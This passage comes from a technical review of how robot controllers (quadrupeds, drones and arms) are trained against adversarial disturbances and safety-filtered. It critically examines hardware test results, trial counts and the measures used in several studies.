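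Successful attacks may still exist even if a new adversary fails to find one. The best-response adversary for the value-based filter on the Spirit S40 missed attacks that another adversary found. Shi and colleagues note that each of their training runs tends to settle on one strategy, and that they can't guarantee to find every weakness.

A weakness can survive retraining, as happened with a simpler policy that walks without sensing the terrain. This policy was deliberately trained with pushes that came mostly from the front or back, which left it vulnerable from the side. The first adversary toppled the robot with leftward pushes. Retraining fixed that, but a second adversary exploited the robot's remaining vulnerability to rightward pushes. A second round of retraining protected it on both sides. For the field-tested policy, the re-attack failed after the first round, which could mean that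 the policy had no comparable weakness left or that the search missed one.

The operator's pushes are a poor substitute for the missing foot forces. Shi and colleagues report no measurements of the pushes, and a person can't coordinate them with false orientation readings that change 50 times a second. People also seem to be poor at finding attacks that make a policy fail. In a simulated contest, 100 volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple the simpler policy, using a joystick to push the robot with up to 100 N along each axis and to alter its sideways and turning commands. Only three succeeded, and their robots survived between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds on average. A learned adversary needed 1.38 seconds, even though it could change its output only five times a second and couldn't read the robot's joints.

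Shi and colleagues also tested the real robot on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress. The robot quickly lost its balance with the original policy but recovered with the retrained one. These trials are a better test than the software attacks of whether the retraining transfers to real slips, but Shi and colleagues don't report how many attempts they made.

### Torque after retraining and other kinds of failure

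A robot could become harder to topple by walking more stiffly and working its motors harder. Average torque gives little sign of this:

| Change after retraining | Flat | Rough | Stairs | Random stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average joint torque (Nm) | +0.42 | −1.76 | +0.26 | −0.26 |
| Average speed error (m/s) | +0.002 | −0.006 | +0.008 | +0.006 |

The motors on the wheeled ANYmal can bear roughly 100 Nm, so even the largest of these changes is small. But an average doesn't show short peaks, and Shi and colleagues don't report how often the retrained robot exceeded its torque limits.

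An adversary can attack those limits directly. Shi and colleagues changed the weights in the adversary's reward to train one that made the simulated robot's body hit a front leg and another that overloaded a knee motor by making the robot land on one foot in an awkward posture. Both attacks used only commands and orientation errors, which software could in principle deliver to a real robot. The re-attacks on hardware tested only for falls, and it is unknown whether the retrained policy would resist these two kinds of attack.

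The study meets three of the four conditions for a direct test: a trained adversary, real hardware, and attacks beyond the limit used in retraining (the 5° attacks). It lacks the fourth, an explicit constraint on the walking policy. The policy still maximizes the same reward as before and has no stated limit on how often it may fall, although falls are central to the adversary's objective.

### Extensions to humanoids, terrain and robot arms

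Later studies have used parts of this procedure. Zhang and colleagues adopted its smoothing penalty for the G1 humanoid but did not run their learned attack on the real robot.

Other studies have stayed in simulation. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) returned to attacking the reward and cut it by 34% on a simulated Aliengo and 45% on a simulated ANYmal. Their fall rates are hard to use. They define the rate as falls per control step and report 0.46% for the undisturbed Aliengo, which would be almost two falls in a full 400-step run, but a run ends at the first fall.

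A learned adversary tends to settle on one strategy. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) addresses this by searching for terrains that make a controller fail in different ways. Training on these terrains improved the performance of simulated two-legged and four-legged robots.

The closest parallel on hardware involves robot arms. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched in simulation for slightly deformed objects that a trained policy could not handle. They tested the policy on many deformed versions of an object, then built each new round from the versions that caused the most failures. They 3D-printed two deformed plugs and had a real arm try to insert each one 40 times. They then retrained a separate copy of the policy on each plug, in simulation only, and tested each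 copy on the real arm.

| Plug | Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 96% | 90% |
| First deformed plug | Original | 25% | 22.5% |
| First deformed plug | Retrained on it | 87.8% | 90% |
| Second deformed plug | Original | 45% | 55% |
| Second deformed plug | Retrained on it | 93.8% | 82.5% |

These rates test a simulator more rigorously than a single threshold with no trial count. The simulated success rate was within 12 percentage points of the real one in every row, and the first deformed plug was the harder one for the original policy both in simulation and on hardware. A printed plug also closely matches its simulated shape, whereas a simulated push on a walking robot's foot is much harder to reproduce.

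A failure here means the plug didn't go in, which may cause no damage, and the policy had no explicit safety limit to violate. Goel and colleagues retested each retrained policy on the original plug and on the deformed plug it had trained with, but did not search for a new shape that would make it fail.

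## Robots facing people and other machines as moving opponents

A person trying to get past a robot can watch it, feint and change direction, so the disturbance depends on what the robot does. Engineers cannot measure this disturbance with a force gauge or list every way a person might move, so they train robots against simulated opponents, then test them against people or machines that behave differently from the simulated ones. The main constraint in these tests is that the robot must not collide with its opponent.

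### A touchdown game against a person

For *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues had a Unitree Go2 play a touchdown game against a person. The attacker tries to reach a target line before time runs out, and the defender tries to stop the attacker. The robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. A collision is the fault of whichever player was closing in on the other faster.

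A method called S2C (Safety to Competence) trained the robot in two stages. The first stage used MAGICS to produce a safety filter, without regard to the target line. In this stage, an adversary played the opponent and tried to make the simulated robot break a safety rule.

In the second stage, the attacking and defending policies played against each other while the filter corrected their actions. A touchdown gave the attacker one point and took one from the defender. About a third of the simulated games used an earlier version of a policy as the opponent, preferably one that won about half its games. This kept the policies from adapting to a single opponent.

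The same filter runs on the real robot. Fifty times a second, it checks the joint movements that the task policy proposes against a learned estimate of the worst-case outcome. If they look unsafe, it searches for the closest movements that look safe. The fallback policy takes over only if this search fails.

Wu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter, which changes every unsafe action and no safe one, would not make the robot easier to beat as long as both players act safely. Any safe tactic that works without the filter also works with it. However, the learned filter is not perfect, and a person may play recklessly.

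### Ten trials in each role

They compared S2C with four other ways of training a safe policy:

- Early termination ends a simulated game as soon as the robot breaks a rule.
- A reward penalty subtracts points for each violation.
- Constrained policy optimization (CPO) changes the policy in small steps, each chosen to keep the expected number of violations within a budget.
- The Lagrangian method enforces such a budget with an adjustable price on violations.

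Each method played ten trials as attacker and ten as defender, for 100 trials in all. Trackers on the robot and the person supplied their positions.

| Method | Attacking: touchdowns | Attacking: trials without a violation | Defending: line held until time ran out | Defending: trials without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Early termination | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
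| Reward penalty | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| CPO | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Lagrangian | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

When attacking, the robot was safe in 80% of trials with S2C, 60% with early termination, 30% with the reward penalty and 20% with the Lagrangian method. With CPO, it broke a rule in every attack. Across both roles, S2C was safe in 17 of 20 trials and early termination in 14, a gap that could easily be due to chance in so small a sample.

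This test of S2C meets all four conditions for a direct test. The simulated opponents were other Go2 robots, so a human was a different kind of opponent from any in training.

The safe rate combines falls, exits from the field and collisions. Wu and colleagues show an example of each but do not count them separately, so it is unknown how often each robot hit the person. The fault rule is lenient by everyday standards, because a person who runs into a slower robot is considered at fault.

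The person moved fastest against S2C, with an average peak speed of 2.14 m/s when the robot attacked and 2.40 m/s when it defended. Against the Lagrangian policy, the averages were 0.74 and 1.10 m/s. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that S2C faced the most demanding opponent. But a person has little reason to run when the robot soon falls, so the speeds may partly reflect how well the robot played. Peak force in the rope-pull trials by Nguyen and colleagues had the same weakness as a measure of how demanding the opponent was.

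### What the baselines had in common with S2C

All four baselines also trained against learning opponents, with the same task-training algorithm, network design, training schedule and domain randomization as S2C. Simply having an opponent in training therefore can't explain the gap.

Unlike the baselines, S2C had an adversary that attacked only safety, learned the task with the filter in place, and kept the filter on the real robot. The hardware results can't separate the effects of these three differences.

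Simulation separates them in part, because Wu and colleagues also added the finished filter to each baseline. These are the results for the attack-and-defense game:

| Method | Win rate without filter | Win rate with filter | Safe rate without filter | Safe rate with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | not tested | 77.5% | not tested | 87.9% |
| Early termination | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
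| Reward penalty | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| CPO | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Lagrangian | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |

The filter made three of the four baselines safer, but none reached S2C's safe rate, and three of them won less often. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies had not learned to work with the filter and kept proposing actions that it had to correct. This is good evidence for training the task policy with the filter in place. How much the adversary contributed is unknown because Wu and colleagues did not test a filter trained against random opponents.

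If the simulated safe rates weight attack and defense equally, they can be compared with the real robot's average safe rate over both roles. On hardware, S2C averaged 85%, early termination 70% and CPO 50%, all within about three percentage points of their simulated rates. The reward penalty and the Lagrangian method both averaged 40%, nearly 30 points below their simulated rates.

The paper points out that a policy that stays within its cost budget against its training opponents can exceed it against a person who plays differently. This could explain the pattern, but early termination and the reward penalty both lack a budget, and only the reward penalty did worse. The pattern could also come from differences between training runs. In simulation, the Lagrangian method's safe rate had a standard deviation of 18 points across runs.

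Wu and colleagues also measured how easily an opponent could exploit each policy, using a simulated game in which both robots try to score. The strongest opponent among the nine tested methods won 11 percentage points more games against S2C than it lost. For the other methods the margin was 54 to 75 points. But they did not train a best-response adversary against the finished S2C policy, so it could be much easier to exploit than they measured, as was the case for the gameplay filter.

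### Safety through passivity

As a defender, CPO had the highest safe rate of any method but the worst task record. The robot moved across the field without challenging the person, who scored in all ten trials.

The constrained problem allows such behavior because a robot that stands still without falling has an expected cost of about zero, which satisfies any budget, however little reward it earns. Under the fault rule, a robot that stands still can't cause a collision, since the person must be the one closing in. Training should still favor a policy that blocks the person safely, because it earns more reward. But a policy that has learned to keep its distance may rarely get close enough to learn to block safely.

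Collision rates alone can also be misleading when a robot moves among pedestrians. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot crossing an area with 20 moving people. One controller followed the social force model, an older method that steers as if people repelled the robot. In a test where the pedestrians moved differently than in training, this controller collided in 6.7% of runs, compared with 8.7% for a learned controller called SafeCrowdNav. However, the social force controller reached its goal in only 12.1% of runs, mostly because it ran out of time, while SafeCrowdNav reached its goal in 91.3%.

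In *From Gambits to Assurances*, Haimin Hu asks whether avoiding a fallen cyclist 99.9% of the time is enough if a self-driving car can do so only by always stopping until the person moves away. Hu also worked on the touchdown game, where a violation ends the trial, so its touchdown and timeout rates count only trials that were both safe and successful. It is harder for a robot to inflate this combined rate by being passive, as long as standing still doesn't count as success.

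The safe rate still helps distinguish unsafe failures from safe ones. Of S2C's three failed attacks, two ended in a violation and one was safe but did not score. All seven failed attacks with the reward penalty ended in a violation.

A robot can still do its task well under a stricter constraint. Yao and colleagues used the Lagrangian method to limit how far their robot intruded into the space around people's current and predicted positions. Tightening that limit to a third of its loosest setting cut collisions from 6.2% to 2.8% and raised the success rate from 93.8% to 97.0%. The average successful trip took 18.5 seconds instead of 13.0, which mattered little because the robot had 50 seconds to arrive. With a 15-second limit, the same change could have lowered the success rate.

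### An adversary that spends as little effort as possible

A disturbance bound that is too large can also make a robot passive. A worst-case adversary can push at its limit indefinitely, so raising the bound to cover a brief, hard shove also requires the robot to allow for a constant push of the same force.

In *LEAP-CBF*, Oswin So, Eric Yu and Chuchu Fan limit the total effort of the disturbance instead of its peak. Their adversary looks for the cheapest way to make the robot fail. From state $x$, with the robot following a fixed fallback policy, the least effort is

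$$J(x) = \min_{d}\ \int_0^T \ell(d_t)\,dt$$

where $T$ is the moment of failure and $\ell$ is the cost of the disturbance $d_t$ at each instant, such as its size or its square. A state from which no disturbance can cause failure has infinite $J$. A state from which the fallback policy fails by itself has a $J$ of zero.

The braking robot shows how this differs from measuring distance. Suppose the fallback brakes with 80 N and effort means force multiplied by time. When the 20 kg robot is 0.4 m from the wall and rolling toward it at 1 m/s, a sudden shove of about 16 N·s will make it crash. If the robot is standing still at the same distance, the shove has to be about 36 N·s, more than twice as much.

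By the same measure, a 400 N shove lasting 0.03 seconds is harmless. It delivers only 12 N·s, so the rolling robot still stops before the wall.

Training includes four steps:

1. The adversary learns to cause failure with the least effort while the fallback policy stays fixed.
2. The fallback policy then trains in undisturbed runs. It learns to avoid states from which failure would take little effort.
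3. The adversary trains again, this time against the finished fallback policy.
4. Further simulated runs refine the estimate of $J$ and identify states where the adversary can't cause a failure or doesn't need to.

The filter keeps the task controller's command if the least effort stays safely above a chosen budget, and otherwise makes the smallest correction it can find. If the least effort falls to the budget or no correction works, the fallback policy takes over. With the exact value of $J$, the filter would guarantee safety against any disturbance whose total effort stays below the budget, but this guarantee does not extend to the learned estimate.

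It also covers the total over a whole run, so an opponent who turns toward the robot ten times may use up the budget even if each turn is easy to avoid.

### A drone that changes course

In the hardware test, a Go2 had 30 seconds to pass four waypoints while avoiding a small Crazyflie drone. The drone turned toward the Go2 at random moments, whereas in training it had flown straight.

Yu and Fan compared their filter, LEAP-CBF, with others, including a worst-case filter based on ISAACS. They plot the safe rate and the remaining distance to the last waypoint but do not state the rates, distances or number of trials. They write that LEAP-CBF performed best and the worst-case filter came second. In one pair of runs, the drone turned into the Go2's path. The Go2 collided when using a filter trained without disturbances but avoided the drone when using LEAP-CBF.

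Reporting both measures is the right way to detect a passive robot, because a robot that stays far from the drone and the waypoints would score well only on safety. Without the figures, readers cannot judge how large the advantage was.

In a simulated crowd, the worst-case filter was unsafe when trained with a small disturbance bound and made little progress when trained with a large one. LEAP-CBF balanced safety and progress better than that filter did at any bound tested, even though LEAP-CBF's adversary had no limit on peak disturbance. This supports limiting the adversary's total effort, at least when disturbances are brief. A steady wind would eventually exceed such a limit, so a limit on force might describe the danger better.

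The study combines a trained adversary, real hardware and an explicit ban on collisions. It is less clear whether training included turns like the drone's. In the simulated tasks with several moving agents, the adversary could disturb both the robot's controls and the other agents'. If it could also do this in training for the hardware test, it could have steered the simulated drone toward the robot. The drone's turns in the test would then depart from its normal flight but resemble attacks used in training.

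### Opponents that step aside or fall behind

Simulated opponents can also be too cooperative. Yao and colleagues trained one version of their policy among pedestrians who avoided the robot and another among pedestrians who ignored it.

| Pedestrians in training | Collisions when pedestrians avoid the robot | Collisions when pedestrians ignore the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the robot | 0.9% | 49.5% |
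| Ignore the robot | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The first policy satisfied its constraint only because other people avoided the robot. The second was safer in both tests because the pedestrians it trained with did not avoid it. Neither policy needed an adversary. Yao and colleagues also ran the second policy on a small wheeled robot among people on an outdoor terrace. They describe individual encounters in which the robot yielded but do not report a collision rate.

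Drone racing tests policies against a person at higher speeds, though without an explicit constraint. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a racing policy against its own earlier versions and 20 other policies, four of which could not perceive their opponents. They then raced it against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, at speeds of up to 22 m/s.

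In five races against Schaepper, a single autonomous drone always finished, while he completed 53% of the course on average. In four races between Schaepper and three autonomous drones, the autonomous drones completed 92% on average and he completed 58%. Schaepper had completed every run when flying alone.

The policy's perfect record in the one-on-one races overstates how well it avoids human opponents. The autonomous drones usually led, and Geles and colleagues note that a leader runs almost no risk of hitting a single rival behind it. In one of the five races, the autonomous drone also made contact with Schaepper's drone in mid-air but still finished.

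They argue that training with varied opponents can make a policy safe without explicit constraints. In simulation, their policy crashed in 23% of cases on average, compared with 78% for policies trained to fly alone. They did not race a constrained policy, so the results support training with varied opponents but do not show that constraints are unnecessary. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) reports that policies rewarded only for beating an opponent transferred to real drones more reliably than policies rewarded for progress along the course.

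### New obstacle layouts without an opponent

A robot can also collide because the obstacles are arranged differently than in training. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) tested this on a Go2 robot without a trained adversary. Its filter looks four seconds ahead to check whether the robot could still brake to a stop without hitting anything. All the obstacles were stationary, and the paper leaves moving ones to future work.

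A Go2 robot trained with SAFTER on five simulated maps ran 30 real trials on each of two new layouts. It succeeded in 73.3% of trials on the first layout and 76.7% on the second. The best competing method on the first layout reached 63.3%, only three fewer successes, and the best on the second reached 16.7%.

The test meets the conditions for constraints, hardware and unseen disturbances, but it lacks a trained adversary. The second layout shows that a filter can help a robot cope with new surroundings even without adversarial training. Cinun and Hu separate timeouts from collisions and falls in simulation but report only successes on hardware, so in a failed hardware trial the robot may have hit an obstacle or stopped safely short of the goal.

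## Quadrotor flights in wind

A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, can't brace itself against the ground as a legged robot can, so it has to resist a sideways gust by tilting its body and speeding up its rotors. The limits that matter most in flight are therefore distance to obstacles, altitude and tilt. Recent flights show that learned controllers trained in simulated wind can cope with wind from real fans. The flights give much less evidence about whether these controllers stay within limits, because most were trained without explicit limits and engineers often measure only how far the drone strays from its path.

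### Fans in a cluttered room

In *WAND*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) flew a quadrotor past obstacles indoors while fans blew on it. A laser scanner measured the distance to obstacles, and a small neural network estimated the wind's push from the last third of a second of motion and thrust readings. The drone subtracts the estimated push from the commanded acceleration, and the estimate is also an input to the navigation policy, which chooses the route.

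Training encouraged the policy to leave more room on the side toward which the wind pushes. If the wind accelerates the drone at $a$ m/s², the desired clearance is $0.5 + 0.3a$ meters, or 1.1 m for a push of 2 m/s². The reward penalizes smaller clearances, but the desired clearance is not a constraint. With only 0.6 m of room under that push, the penalty is 2 points per step, which flying toward the goal at 2 m/s offsets.

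Tang and colleagues flew each of four systems ten times in each of two layouts:

| System | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| Full method | 18 of 20 |
| Push canceled, but policy not given the estimate | 13 of 20 |
| NavRL, an earlier learned policy | 11 of 20 |
| EGO-Planner, a conventional planner | 10 of 20 |

If the first two systems were equally good, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in eight. The simulations provide stronger evidence for giving the policy the estimate. In a simulated 7.5 m/s crosswind from one side, the second system collided in all 20 runs and the full method in none. Tang and colleagues do not report collisions separately from other failures for the real flights.

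The fans produced wind of up to about 7.2 m/s, below the 7.5 to 15 m/s peaks of the steady winds and gusts used in training. The estimator had also trained on ten minutes of real flight, probably in the same fan wind. The way the wind varied across the room was new to the navigation policy. The simulated wind usually changed over time but was the same everywhere at any moment, whereas a fan blows on one area and obstacles deflect the air.

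### Gates and moving fans

*GustPilot* (Habel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports 80 flights of a 50 g Crazyflie through a series of gates. A learned policy chose the drone's velocity, and a hand-designed controller, the tracker, made the drone follow it. The tracker compares the measured acceleration with the desired one and adjusts the thrust to cancel the difference. If wind accelerates the drone sideways by 1 m/s² when it should be holding its speed, the tracker adds enough thrust to accelerate it by 1 m/s² the other way.

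The table shows the results with this tracker and, in the last column, with the Crazyflie's standard one. Some of the gate hits were calculated from the published overall scores.

| Scenario | Peak wind | Flights completed | Gate hits | Position error | Completed with standard tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six gates, no wind | None | 10 of 10 | 1 in 60 passes | 12.7 cm | 9 of 10 |
| Six gates, four fixed fans | 2.4 m/s | 10 of 10 | 3 in 60 passes | 11.9 cm | 0 of 10 |
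| Four gates, a fan following the drone | 3.5 m/s | 10 of 10 | 5 in 40 passes | 11.0 cm | 6 of 10 |
| Four gates, one moving, and a following fan | 1.8 m/s | 9 of 10 | 5 in 40 passes | 12.5 cm | 0 of 10 |

Both versions used the same policy design and training procedure, so most of the robustness to wind came from the hand-designed tracker. The headline success rate of 94.6% is an average of the rates for completed flights, gates passed and passes without a hit. This average obscures how often the drone hit a gate frame in wind, which was about once in every eleven passes.

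The real wind of 3.5 m/s was probably near the top of the training range. The simulated fan produced jets of 1 to 10 m/s, but that is the speed at the fan, and it falls quickly with distance. At 0.45 m, about as close as the real fan came, the strongest simulated jet has slowed to roughly 3 m/s, before any added gusts. The arrangement was clearly new, since training had included only one gate and one fan at a time, and people moved the real fan to follow the drone.

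### Added weight instead of wind

Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, also built a learned disturbance estimator, but they tested their real drone with added loads rather than wind. In simulation, they applied random forces of up to 0.1 N along each axis, about a third of the weight of their 31.5 g Crazyflie.

A policy trained under these forces without an estimator oscillated badly, even with no load. Its position error was 11.1 cm, compared with 7.4 cm for a policy trained without disturbances, and Saj and colleagues considered it unsafe to fly with heavier loads. A policy that received the estimated forces and torques kept its error between 2.4 and 3.0 cm with up to 25% extra weight at the quadrotor's center. Both policies trained under the same range of forces, so the forces alone don't explain the oscillation.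 Without the estimates, a policy may have to react to every small error as if an outside force were pushing the quadrotor.

The 25% load adds about 0.08 N, which is within the training range. A load swinging from a thread is more likely to be a disturbance that was absent from training. With a 4.7 g load, the drone's error was 5.5 cm on figure eights that took 15 seconds and 14.1 cm on those that took three seconds. It never strayed more than 22 cm from its path. Training runs ended with a penalty if the drone left a 0.6 m boundary, but Saj and colleagues set no limit for the real flights.

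### Position error and broken limits

Position error can be a poor substitute for a count of violations, even though it is easy to log and compare and a drone that strays far from its path is more likely to hit something. In the flights by Habel and colleagues, the drone had its largest position error without wind, when it hit one gate in 60 passes, and its smallest with the following fan, when it hit five in 40. These counts are small, and the gates were arranged differently in the two sets of flights.

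Position error is also usually reported as an average, which can hide the worst moments. A 5 cm error at the edge of a gate can cause a collision, even though a 20 cm error in open air is harmless.

In *Improving Wind Resistance Performance of Cascaded PID Controlled Quadcopters*, Ishihara, Hazama and colleagues (2023) flew drones outdoors using a conventional controller, with and without a learned correction added to its output. In wind of about 13 m/s from a large fan, the correction reduced the maximum error, which is the more useful measure, from 1.69 to 0.78 m and the average error from 0.34 to 0.22 m.

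Both averages are far below 1 m, but the conventional controller strayed more than 1 m from the target position several times, while the corrected one never did. Only the conventional controller could have hit a wall 1 m from the target, but both could have hit one at 0.5 m. Whether a flight is safe therefore depends on a limit that nobody stated. The maximum can also be incomplete. Ishihara and colleagues left height out of their results for a weaker blower because gusts disturbed the altitude sensor.

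The 13 m/s test wind was weaker than the training wind, which ranged from 15 to 25 m/s. But the fan blew continuously and produced complex currents, whereas the simulated wind blew at full speed for three seconds. The real drone was also a different model from the simulated one and about 45% heavier.

*Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) compares seven controllers on a real Crazyflie in winds of 1.5 to 2.5 m/s. Their average errors ranged from 8.8 to 11.0 cm, but without a limit on error, we can't tell whether that difference of about 2 cm matters for safety. In disturbance tests for *RAPTOR* (2025), which included a strong fan and blows from a tool, a quadrotor lost altitude and then recovered. This is a success if the aim is to stay in the air, but the drop could violate a minimum altitude requirement.

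*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a quadrotor a 3 m ceiling and a limit of 1 m to either side, and reports no violations in runs from 1,000 starting states. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also counts violations and includes flights with real Crazyflies, but the 17-fold reduction it reports is for violations during simulated training.

### Control authority

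Whether any policy could keep a limit in wind depends on the drone's control authority, the force and torque its motors can supply beyond what it needs to stay up. Suppose the wind would accelerate a drone sideways by $a$. To hover, the drone must tilt into the wind by an angle $\theta$ and raise its thrust $T$ above its weight $mg$:

$$\tan\theta = \frac{a}{g}, \qquad \frac{T}{mg} = \sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{a}{g}\right)^2}$$

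*Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (Huang, 2026) compares two drones with very different control authority in simulation. The tilt and thrust in this table come from applying the formula to Huang's rough figures for how hard the wind pushes.

| | 27 g drone | 830 g racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum thrust | 2.25 times its weight | 4.17 times its weight |
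| Top speed | 8.3 m/s | 55.6 m/s |
| Push from an 8 m/s wind | About 8 m/s² | About 0.5 m/s² |
| Tilt needed to hover in that wind | 39° | 3° |
| Thrust needed | 1.3 times its weight | Barely more than its weight |

Huang counts a tilt above 60° as a crash, so the small drone has only about 20° left to counter gusts. A tilt limit can therefore conflict with a position limit. If the small drone had to stay below 30°, no policy could hold it in place in this wind.

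Top speed gives an even simpler check, because hovering in a 12 m/s wind is like flying at 12 m/s through still air. A drone with a top speed of 8.3 m/s would drift downwind at 3.7 m/s or more and eventually break any limit on distance from its target. In the simulations, all controllers failed on the small drone at 12 m/s. No policy could keep the limit in that case, as with the braking robot under an 80 N push.

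In turbulence averaging 8 m/s, the learned policies crashed the small drone in 36% to 58% of runs, while a conventional controller tuned for that drone crashed it in at most 10%. The drone therefore had enough control authority in most of these runs, but the policies used it badly. Huang concludes that control authority, not the realism of the training wind, limits robustness. This conclusion fits the results at 12 m/s much better than those at 8 m/s.

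The same check applies to the real fan tests. In the conditions where the standard tracker failed in all ten flights by Habel and colleagues, the other tracker completed nine or ten flights with the same model of drone, so the wind did not require more than the motors could produce.

### Which training wind worked best

Huang's main question was whether more realistic wind in training produces a more robust policy. Huang trained policies in five kinds of wind, from none to a detailed simulation of airflow near the ground, and tested each policy in all five. The simple gusts rise smoothly to a peak and fall again. Adding up the published crash rates for the racing drone gives these totals:

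| Training wind | Crashes in 250 test runs |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Simple random gusts | 4 |
| Statistical turbulence | 22 |
| Turbulence with added vortices and gust fronts | 2 |
| Detailed airflow simulation | 5 |

Huang writes that the policy trained on simple gusts did best in every test, but the published crash rates don't quite support this. That policy crashed once in each of the three turbulent test winds, while the policy trained with added vortices never crashed in them. A difference of one crash in 50 runs means little, so it is safer to conclude that training on simple gusts worked about as well as training on simulations that need much more computation.

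Huang reports that simple gusts again ranked first for the small drone. Yet the lowest crash rate given for that drone in 8 m/s turbulence was 36%, for the policy trained without wind. There were also only five policies per drone for each training wind, so one or two poor training runs could greatly affect the totals.

A conventional controller tuned for the racing drone never crashed it and kept it closer to its target in wind than any learned policy did. Another conventional controller, with settings from the 27 g drone, crashed the racing drone in every windy test. Comparing a learned policy only with a badly tuned controller would therefore make learning look much better than it is.

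### Earlier training with disturbances

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control*, Deshpande, Minai and Kumar (2021) trained a simulated quadrotor to fly to a fixed point. At each time step, a learned adversary had a 10% chance of taking over the motors. They kept this chance low so that the policy could still learn.

Deshpande and colleagues then varied the drone's mass from half to twice its training value and replaced the adversary with random motor noise. The adversarially trained policy earned more reward than an ordinary one, even with the original mass and no noise. That last result calls for caution, because the ordinary policy may simply have trained badly. They did not set a safety limit or fly a real drone. They suggest domain randomization as a complement to the adversary.

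Javeed and López Jiménez (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CrazyFlie 2.X Quadrotor*, found little benefit from training with disturbances. In simulation, they trained one policy with pushes that changed direction at random and another without pushes. When they pushed both, the policy trained without pushes did as well or better.

Their measure partly explains this. The reward depended on distance to the target, and a sideways push sometimes increased the reward, apparently by helping the drone reach the target sooner. The reward can therefore rise even when a disturbance makes the drone harder to control. On the real Crazyflie, they created wind by hand and report that the drone returned to its hovering point, but they give no wind speeds or errors. They do not report a real flight comparing the two policies.

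### The closest flights to an adversary with an explicit limit

There appears to be no published flight test of a policy trained with both a learned adversary and an explicit limit on tilt, altitude or distance. The closest is *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025), which computes its adversarial disturbances instead of training a policy to choose them. All the studies in this table used real drones in flight, so the table covers only the other three conditions.

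| Flight study | Trained adversary | Explicit constraint | Unseen disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | No | No, reward penalties | Partly, wind varied across the room |
| Habel and colleagues | No | No, reward penalties | Yes, new layouts and a following fan |
| Saj and colleagues | No | No, reward penalties | Probably, a swinging load |
| Ishihara and colleagues | No | No | Yes in duration and drone model, no in wind speed |
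| Javeed and López Jiménez | No | No | Not shown |
| *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* | Computed, not learned | Yes, distance to obstacles | Only differences between simulator and drone |

In the closest study, an expert controller flies a simulated quadrotor while an algorithm searches two seconds ahead for the disturbance that poses the greatest risk of collision. The search uses 1,000 samples, with disturbances of up to half the drone's control limit. A neural network then learns to imitate the expert from these flights, which include recoveries from dangerous positions.

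In simulation, the policy trained with adversarial disturbances avoided obstacles in 73% of runs, compared with 41% for a policy that imitated an undisturbed expert. On the real quadrotor, the first policy's rate stayed about the same and the second's fell to 25%. The researchers restarted the simulator from just before one of the second policy's real collisions, and the simulated drone missed the obstacle. This suggests that differences between the simulator and the real drone caused the crash, and that adversarial training helped the first policy tolerate such differences.

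Other studies cover parts of the missing test. *MADR* (2025) combines an adversary, a collision limit and wind in simulation. Its drone avoided a pillar under worst-case wind forces in 98.9% of 100,000 runs, compared with 86.6% for ISAACS, the method used in the rope tests on quadrupeds. Yuan, Hall and colleagues had already released *safe-control-gym* (2021), free simulation software that supports explicit constraints, wind-like forces and adversarial training for quadrotors.

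In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with obstacle avoidance as an explicit constraint and transferred it to real hardware without further training. Their constraint gives extra weight to the worst moments of a flight, so a brief violation is less likely to be averaged away. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) describes a real drone flying through a canyon scenario under unknown disturbances. The drone updates its estimate of the disturbance during flight and adjusts its safety constraints to match. Flying either system in a measured wind stronger than any in its training and counting violations would directly test whether an explicit limit holds.

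## Robot arms and wheeled robots

Robot arms bolted to a table can't fall over and wheeled robots seldom do, so their constraints instead cover contact force, joint range, dropped objects and collisions. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no hardware study of an arm that meets all four conditions for a direct test. Older studies are more useful and include the best-known evidence that adversarial training can make a robot worse at its ordinary task.

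### People interfering with real arms

*HyperSim* (2026), the closest of the recent arm studies, adds adversarial trajectories to the simulated data used to train an arm's policy. In the hardware test, an operator abruptly disturbed the target object while the policy was running. The arm succeeded in 60% of trials when its policy was trained with the adversarial data and 25% when it was trained without them. If each rate comes from 20 trials, as the multiples of 5% suggest, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. The adversarial data were meant to prepare the policy for sudden changes, so this disturbance may not have been new to it. The test measured task success, not whether the arm stayed within a limit.

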